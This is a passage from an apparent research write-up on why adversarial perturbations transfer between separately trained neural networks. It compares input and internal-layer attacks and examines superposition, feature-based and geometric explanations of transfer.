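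Image perturbations succeeded about as often on the new networks as on the source networks, or slightly less often. Internal-layer perturbations worked on the source networks but mostly failed on the new ones. Those added after the first layer sometimes transferred, possibly because separately trained networks differ less at that stage. Using more source networks did not noticeably improve transfer.

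The input perturbations may have been very large, with l-infinity limits from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest limit is about eight times the common limit of 8/255, and the largest lets an attacker replace the whole image. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how input and internal attacks differ than about how well small perturbations transfer.

The failure of internal attacks also does not prove that the networks learned different features. Two networks could compute the same internal quantities but store them in a different order, and a vector made for one would usually fail on the other. A follow-up experiment could use clean images to fit a linear map from one network's layer to the other's, then apply it to the perturbation. If the layers differ mainly by an invertible matrix, the attack should then transfer.

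Gupta and colleagues found the same general pattern in language models and vision-language models. Internal perturbations rarely transferred between independently developed language models, whose representations of the same text had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. They transferred between versions fine-tuned from the same model, where the average was above 0.9.

### What shared behaviour explains

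This theorem does not explain why separately trained networks would compute similar functions, because it assumes that they do. For attacks to transfer, the networks must agree on perturbed inputs as well as have similar accuracy. On the XOR dataset, a linear and a quadratic model were both accurate on clean images but responded differently to perturbed ones.

An attack can transfer between two networks even if their scores don't agree exactly. Suppose a positive score means the network is correct, and the two networks' scores differ by at most η on every input the attacker can reach. Then any attack that pushes the source network's score below −η also fools the target.

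For the superposition account, Stevinson and colleagues prove that two networks share their best attacks if a single rotation turns all of one network's directions and scoring vectors into the other's. Two such networks compute the same function, so this is a special case of the result by Gupta and colleagues.

In general, even the angles between concepts can differ. Tripling the second coordinate of every stored direction in network B and dividing the second coordinate of every scoring vector by three leaves all the scores unchanged. The cosine between the stored directions of concepts 1 and 3 falls from 0.71 to 0.32, but every input attack still transfers perfectly. So similar angles can be a sign that two networks make the same errors, but transfer does not require them.

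Tramèr and colleagues' conditions have a related limitation. Rotating the features does not change Δ or pseudo-linearity, but applying other invertible matrices can change both. So one network can meet the conditions while another that computes the same function fails them, even though the class-mean shift fools both on the same inputs. Pseudo-linearity concerns a single feature map and does not compare two models' representations, although Gupta and colleagues cite it as an explanation based on mismatched internal geometry between models.

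The features account needs less adjustment, because Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function of the input and do not require a network to store it in a particular place. Two networks with the same output function share at least that function as a feature, however different their internal layers are. Comparing internal layers can therefore miss features the networks share. The tests of slightly robust source models partly avoid this problem, because they perturb the input and compare the target network's outputs only with each other.
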